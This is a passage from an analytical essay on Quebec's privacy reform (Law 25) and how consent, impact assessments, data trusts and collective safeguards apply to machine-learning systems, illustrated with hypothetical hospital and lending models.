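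Several respondents thought a privacy assessment was not enough and wanted to add an analysis of the algorithm's impact, a study of discrimination risks, review by an ethics committee or certification by an independent body. Suppose the hospital's model predicts 80% of readmissions among patients who speak French or English, but only 55% among patients who need an interpreter. Reviewers who looked only at confidentiality could approve the project because the hospital had removed the names, encrypted the files and restricted access. An analysis of the algorithm's effects should reveal that patients who need an interpreter will more often miss out on nurses' visits.

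Vincent Gautrais, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Aubin, a practising lawyer, offer a Quebec model for a broader assessment in *Modèle d'évaluation des facteurs relatifs à la circulation des données* (2022). The title adapts the French name for a privacy impact assessment, replacing "private life" with "the circulation of data". They describe the model as a way to protect privacy and other rights and freedoms in both the development and the use of AI. Under it, the hospital would have to consider equality as well as secrecy, both when training a system and when deploying it. Gautrais and Déziel are both affiliated with the research network OBVIA, but Déziel did not contribute to the model.

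Respondents agreed less on who should have to carry out these assessments. Some opposed making every kind of assessment compulsory, and one wanted the duty to depend on the size of the business or on the amount and sensitivity of the information. The CAI accepted that an assessment can be shorter when the risk is lower, but it rejected an exemption for small businesses because a business with few resources can build a very intrusive system.

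An assessment before the project starts has the same weakness as consent, because the hospital cannot yet know what its model will find. But the hospital can repeat the assessment after training the model, before nurses see any scores, and again every year. The CAI's principles provided for periodic revision. A patient who signed a form at admission has no comparable opportunity to reassess her decision, and she has no means of testing the model.

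A more serious objection is that organisations assess their own risks. The hospital has paid for the model and wants to use it, so the people who write the assessment may be inclined to find the risks acceptable. Independent certification would reduce this problem. So would having organisations obtain the CAI's authorisation for AI systems that do not rely on consent, as suggested in the consultation. Both cost money, and prior authorisation could create long queues at a regulator that already considers itself short of staff.

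In 2026 the CAI recommended less demanding measures, including that each organisation keep a register of its assessments and that public bodies publish a summary in some circumstances. It would also require an algorithmic impact analysis for AI systems meant to make automated decisions about people. A hospital might argue that this requirement does not cover its model because the model only advises a nurse. As a more ambitious step, the CAI invites legislators to consider controls on technologies before they reach the public, drawing on product safety law. Under this approach, a developer could not rely on patients' consent to excuse an unsafe model.

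### Protecting groups

All these duties could still apply to patients one at a time. Déziel's algorithmic groups suggest that some harms need a collective response, but he uses them to criticise individual control, which is not the same as proposing an institution to protect them.

The Ligue des droits et libertés (2020), a Quebec human rights organisation, makes a broader collective argument in a brief to the federal privacy commissioner. It objects that facial recognition, connected objects, voice assistants, sensors in smart cities and the mass extraction of data from social networks are all developing without control or public debate. It warns that together they seem about to destroy any possibility of private life and damage many other human rights. In a second brief that year, on Bill 64, the Ligue called Quebec's privacy statutes of the 1980s and 1990s inadequate for the internet age,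 particularly given the rapid development of AI.

The Ligue is concerned with society as a whole, while an algorithmic group may consist of 400 strangers with similar phones. This difference affects the remedy, because a legislature can hold a public debate open to everyone on whether hospitals should predict their patients' behaviour at all, but it cannot easily invite a group that a model won't create until next month.

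The CAI's consultation document mentions data trusts, a solution others had proposed. In a data trust, a trustee manages data on behalf of one or more beneficiaries. The hospital's patients could place their records in a trust, and the hospital would have to negotiate with the trustee before training its model. The trustee could hire experts, demand tests and refuse bad terms, which no patient could do alone. This would correct some of the imbalance of power that makes individual consent weak.

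A trust would not correct the problem of other people's data. The trustee works for the 40,000 people whose records are in the trust, but the hospital will use the model on its next patients, who may not be among them. A trustee could negotiate excellent terms for the beneficiaries and still help to produce a model that harms outsiders. Even among the beneficiaries, some would gain from the model and others would lose. A trust improves consent by letting a specialist give it for many people at once, but protecting everyone else requires rules on use. Legislators could also require the trustee to consider outsiders, although this might conflict with loyalty to the beneficiaries.

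The CAI's 2026 report suggests considering collective management of personal information and duties for parties in a dominant position. It also recommends, more modestly, that in some circumstances public bodies assessing a project's risks consult a committee representing the people affected and take the committee's views into account. The hospital would have to consult such a committee and consider its advice, but could still go ahead against it.

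The usual objection to protecting algorithmic groups is that they have no representative, and a committee of patients only partly answers it. Its members could not speak for a cluster the model has not yet produced, and the committee might include only patients with the time and confidence to attend meetings. They could still tell the hospital which mistakes patients would find hardest to accept, such as missing someone who lives alone. After training, the hospital could check how often the model makes those mistakes and for whom. If it found that the model failed patients who needed an interpreter, it could correct the model or stop using it without first finding someone to represent those patients.

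## Consent after Quebec's 2021 privacy reform

Quebec's legislators adopted several of these alternatives in Law 25 but kept consent. The law received assent on 22 September 2021 and came into force in stages on the same date in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with most provisions taking effect in 2023. The regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, had wanted the reform to go further. In its brief on the bill, *Projet de loi no 64* (2020), it called the reform potentially historic but recommended considering the limits of consent as a way for citizens to control their information, and asked for provisions on AI.

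### Rules that do not depend on consent

The reform made valid consent harder to obtain. Under section 14 of the private-sector Act, a business that requests consent in writing must now keep the request separate from any other information it gives the customer, and must help her understand the request if she asks. Other parts of the Act matter more for machine learning. The statute for public bodies has close equivalents to the provisions below.

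| Section | In force | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 22 September 2023 | A business must make a privacy impact assessment for any project to acquire, develop or overhaul a system that handles personal information. | The business assesses its own project and need not publish the result. |
| 8.1 | 22 September 2023 | A business that collects information with technology able to identify, locate or profile people must first tell them so and explain how to activate these functions. | One person's choice does not affect what the business learns from others. |
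| 12 | 22 September 2023 | A business may reuse information without consent for compatible purposes, or for research and statistics if it de-identifies the information. | The person cannot refuse. |
| 12.1 | 22 September 2023 | A business must tell a person when software alone has made a decision about her, explain the decision on request and let her present observations to an employee who can review it. | The section does not cover decisions in which an employee takes a real part. |
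| 21 | 22 September 2022 | A business may communicate information for research without consent after a privacy impact assessment. | The person cannot refuse. |
| 27 | 22 September 2024 | A person may obtain computerised information that she supplied, in a format she can take elsewhere. | The right excludes information that the business created or inferred. |

These rules help most when an organisation makes a decision about an identified person, and least when it finds patterns in data about many people. Anne, the borrower placed in a group with a 20% default rate, gains most from section 12.1. If software alone refuses her loan, the lender must tell her so. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the refusal, so she could learn that her recent move and prepaid phone counted against her. She can then tell an employee that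 she has always paid her debts. Déziel's critique starts from inferences that people cannot foresee, and section 12.1 lets people learn of some of them without relying on a consent form.

But section 12.1 covers only Anne's own case. She can ask the lender to correct wrong information, but her address and phone number are accurate. The section gives her no right to challenge the lender's choice to treat renters with prepaid phones as a category.

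Section 8.1 defines profiling broadly, as collecting and using personal information to assess characteristics such as a person's health, finances, interests or behaviour. According to the Commission d'accès à l'information's *Document de rétroaction* (2023), which replies to comments on its consent guidelines, the section's wording requires organisations to leave profiling functions off by default. If a shopper never turns on profiling in a store's app, the app does not assess her individually. But the store can still learn from customers who do turn it on, and if it then raises prices in her neighbourhood, she pays more too.

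The impact assessment in section 3.3 comes closer to protecting a group, because the lender has to study the whole system rather than one borrower's file. Under the Act, the assessment must be proportionate to the sensitivity of the information, the purpose it will be used for, its quantity and distribution, and the medium that holds it. A conscientious lender would also check whether its model makes more mistakes about some borrowers than others, but this list does not clearly require that.

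Section 12 relaxed the consent requirement at a stage where Déziel already considers consent weak. The lender could reuse past customers' records to build its model if that purpose is compatible with the original one. It might also rely on the research exception, although it is debatable whether developing a commercial credit model counts as research. Oulaï and colleagues describe how legislators narrowed the list of exceptions. An earlier amendment would have allowed reuse for a business's ordinary administrative practices, including managing resources and employees, and would have let the government add more exceptions by regulation. The final text kept only the exceptions for fraud prevention, security and delivering a product or service the person requested, and dropped the power to add others.

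Section 27 lets Anne take the details she gave the lender to a competitor, but not the score the lender calculated from them. This exclusion shows that legislators had inferences in mind. It also supports the CAI's view in the Val-des-Cerfs decision that an inference can be personal information, since legislators would otherwise have had little reason to exclude it. Commercial lawyers soon alerted their clients to the CAI's view, as in Dentons' *Generating Information With AI May Be Considered A Collection Of Personal Information* (2023).

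Since September 2023 the CAI has been able to fine a business that breaches the new duties up to $10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts can impose higher fines for offences.

### The 2023 dispute over valid consent

Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) consulted on its draft consent guidelines from 16 May to 2 July 2023, according to its consultation page. Fifty people and organisations made about 570 comments, most of which came from the private sector. In the questionnaires, 9 of 13 private-sector organisations judged the draft negatively, compared with 1 of 9 public bodies. These numbers are small, but the CAI saw the same tendencies in the longer briefs.

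Business lawyers did not necessarily oppose the reform itself. In *Mémoire présenté à la Commission d'accès à l'information*, written for the law firm Fasken, Aylwin, Grenier and colleagues (2023) say the reform had become urgent. The dispute was over how far the CAI could go in interpreting it. Another large law firm, BLG, argues in its *Mémoire concernant les lignes directrices sur les critères de validité du consentement* that some of the CAI's interpretations went beyond the statute and the legislature's intention. BLG wanted to reserve express consent for situations that justify it and where no exception applies. By contrast, the consumer group Option consommateurs, in *Guidelines 2023-1 on consent validity criteria* (2023), supports preferring express consent by default and asks the CAI to recommend that companies obtain consent whenever possible.

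Déziel, Benyekhlef, Gautrais and Meeùs wrote the brief from OBVIA, the only group of academic experts among the 19 organisations that submitted briefs by invitation. The CAI summarised all comments anonymously, so its reply does not show what the four authors asked for or whether their brief led to any particular change.

The CAI conceded several points of form. It removed the phrase "priority to express consent", although it still generally recommends express consent. It accepted that a request need only be clear to most people. It also added the idea of a reasonable interval between repeated requests, but maintained that relentless requests pressure people and make their consent less free.

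Many respondents had complained that the draft guidelines seemed to create new obligations. Diane Poitras, president of the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), said in the press release announcing the final text, *Critères de validité du consentement* (2023), that the guidelines lacked the force of law and that the CAI had taken care to separate legal obligations from good practices. The final guidelines came out on 31 October, more than five weeks after most of Law 25 had taken effect, so businesses had to adapt to the new rules without them.

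Many respondents wanted to group related purposes and ask for consent once. The CAI kept its strict reading of section 14 and clarified only that a business need not repeat the entire presentation for each purpose. It admitted that separate requests can tire people into agreeing without thinking. In its view, this tension comes from the law, which still gives consent an important role, so people who object should raise it with the legislature.

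The CAI also refused to state that people had implicitly consented to the processing of information collected before 22 September 2023. Law 25 has no transitional rule on this, and each organisation has to consider whether its circumstances require new consent. Unless an exception applies, a company that wants to train a model on ten years of customer records therefore cannot assume its old consent forms are enough.

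The argument about necessity matters more for Déziel's critique. Some respondents claimed that the necessity rule applies only when an organisation collects information. The Commission d'accès à l'information maintained that it applies at every stage of the information's life, citing case law dating back to a 2003 judgment of the Court of Québec. If the Commission is right, the lender must justify its application form and also its analysis, the stage at which it draws inferences.

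Otherwise, the consultation barely addressed his critique. The CAI grouped the main comments under 53 headings, none of which covers inferences drawn from other people's data. Respondents argued about how often to ask people for consent and in what words, but the answers make little difference to Anne. The CAI also said that exceptions to consent are no less valid than consent, but it urged organisations to prefer consent where circumstances allow, because people have no right to object when an organisation relies on an exception.

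### Déziel's assessment of the reform

Déziel spoke about the reform to Université Laval's news service after its first stage took effect. He said it reinvigorated Quebec's privacy legislation, and he welcomed that it addressed profiling and biometric data. He thought Quebec compared fairly well with other jurisdictions, having modelled its reform on the European Union's regulation.

Asked what remained to be done, Déziel gave the example of police facial recognition. Officers need a specific warrant to search a home or intercept a call, but not to identify someone in a crowd by their face, a practice he considers intrusive. He said that reading facial features anonymously is different but also causes some concern, and cited a pilot project that analysed shoppers' behaviour on video at Place Ste-Foy, a shopping centre in Quebec City.

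Déziel did not mention consent in the published interview, but his examples fit his earlier critique. A person in a crowd has no practical way to refuse facial recognition, and a warrant requirement protects her without any action on her part. The shopping centre example is closer to the problem of algorithmic groups, since a company may learn how different kinds of people behave without identifying any of them.

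Déziel warned against fatalism, saying the worst outcome would be for citizens to believe it is too late or too difficult to protect privacy in a digital world. His 2018 articles argue that people cannot control what organisations infer about them, which could lead a reader to that belief. It would follow only if individual control were the sole form of protection, which he denies. His praise for the reform is still in some tension with the central place the reform gives to consent, and a short interview for the general public does not resolve this. He may regard the reform as a real improvement that does not answer his main objection.

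### Consent as a myth

In *Profilage en ligne et protection des renseignements personnels* (2023), Ledy Rivas Zannou argues that individuals cannot, in practice, effectively control their information in today's digital environments. He cites in support the 2020 OBVIA paper that Déziel edited with Benyekhlef and Gaumond, and refers to a 2018 book on privacy law by Benyekhlef and Déziel for a critical analysis of consent.

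Zannou, a doctoral candidate at the Université de Montréal at the time, calls consent to online profiling a myth. He traces the idea of consent to a theory of contract in which a free and capable individual binds himself by his own will. Online, companies ask for agreement so often that people give it hastily. Consent then stops protecting people and becomes a permission that companies collect, which he calls a "passport to non-protection".

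Zannou draws his evidence mostly from privacy policies, which he finds too long yet incomplete, with information scattered across links. He cites a study which found that, in 2022, 46% of Quebecers aged 16 to 65 were below the literacy level needed to interpret long or dense texts. He also points to a 2019 decision in which the French data protection authority sanctioned Google because users had to accept all its data processing, including personalised advertising, as a block. He considers Law 25's requirement of simple and clear language a step in the right direction, but not enough.

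Déziel still wants to keep consent. He would first identify where it can protect people and where it is useless. Then, following the legal scholar Yves Poullet, he proposes that service providers, users' associations and public authorities negotiate privacy terms in advance. They would decide what is acceptable, what is excluded and which choices to leave to the company and perhaps to the individual.

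The collective negotiation Zannou proposes could address more than the problems he describes. Better notices could fix some of those problems, but negotiation could also deal with inferences. If the parties agreed that lenders may not score people by the type of phone they use, Anne would benefit even though she had never signed anything. Such an agreement would work much like a rule on use, except that the lenders would have to accept it first. Zannou does not explain what would happen if the negotiations failed, and a lender that profits from the score has a strong incentive to let them fail.

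### Consent as one safeguard among several

Oulaï and colleagues, who wrote before most of Law 25 took effect, see more value in individual consent. Consent tied to a specific purpose protects consumers against unexpected uses of their data, and requiring a separate written request stops a business from hiding that request among its general conditions. But they doubt that consumers have real control now that AI is widespread. They quote OBVIA's remark that organisations may use data people generate without even knowing the data exist.

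They also find that Quebec adopted the European definition of consent but not its legal role. Under the European regulation, consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. The others include performing a contract, meeting a legal obligation, and pursuing legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights do not override, so a European company often doesn't need to ask for consent. In Quebec, consent remains central, and Oulaï and colleagues fear that constant requests could wear out and ultimately harm the consumers they are supposed to protect.

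Quebec's bar association recommended adding legal grounds other than consent, following the European model. The CAI had reservations about adding legitimate interests as a ground because it thought the exception for compatible purposes already gave businesses enough flexibility. The federal privacy commissioner warned against reading that exception too broadly.

The CAI's caution is understandable, because businesses could interpret "legitimate interests" broadly. But in Europe a person can object to processing based on legitimate interests, including profiling, and the organisation must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. Quebec's exceptions don't include this right. In this respect, Anne might have more say under the European rule, even though it looks more permissive.

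Oulaï and colleagues conclude that combining consent with stronger transparency and accountability would suit consumers. Law 25 provides something close to this, and it is a reasonable approach for customers who deal directly with a business. The researchers say much less about people whom a business judges using other customers' data.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Consent requirements still give regulators considerable power over companies that collect information directly from identifiable people. In February 2025, the CAI barred the grocery chain Metro from launching a facial recognition system to spot suspected shoplifters because Metro did not plan to obtain shoppers' express consent. Few shoplifters would have consented, so the requirement effectively banned the system. That September, the CAI and three other Canadian privacy regulators found that TikTok had not obtained valid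 consent for the tracking and profiling it used to target content and advertisements.

The federal Bill C-27 died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. It would have let businesses use personal information without consent for legitimate interests that outweighed any adverse effect on the person. Quebec had declined to adopt a similar exception. The bill also contained a separate act on AI.

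In its 2026 five-year report, the CAI asks Quebec legislators to amend the law again. Under its proposed change to the definition of personal information, Anne would not have to argue that her score is covered. The algorithmic impact analysis it recommends could do more for the other renters in her group, because a lender that automates its decisions would have to examine its scoring system even if none of them complained.
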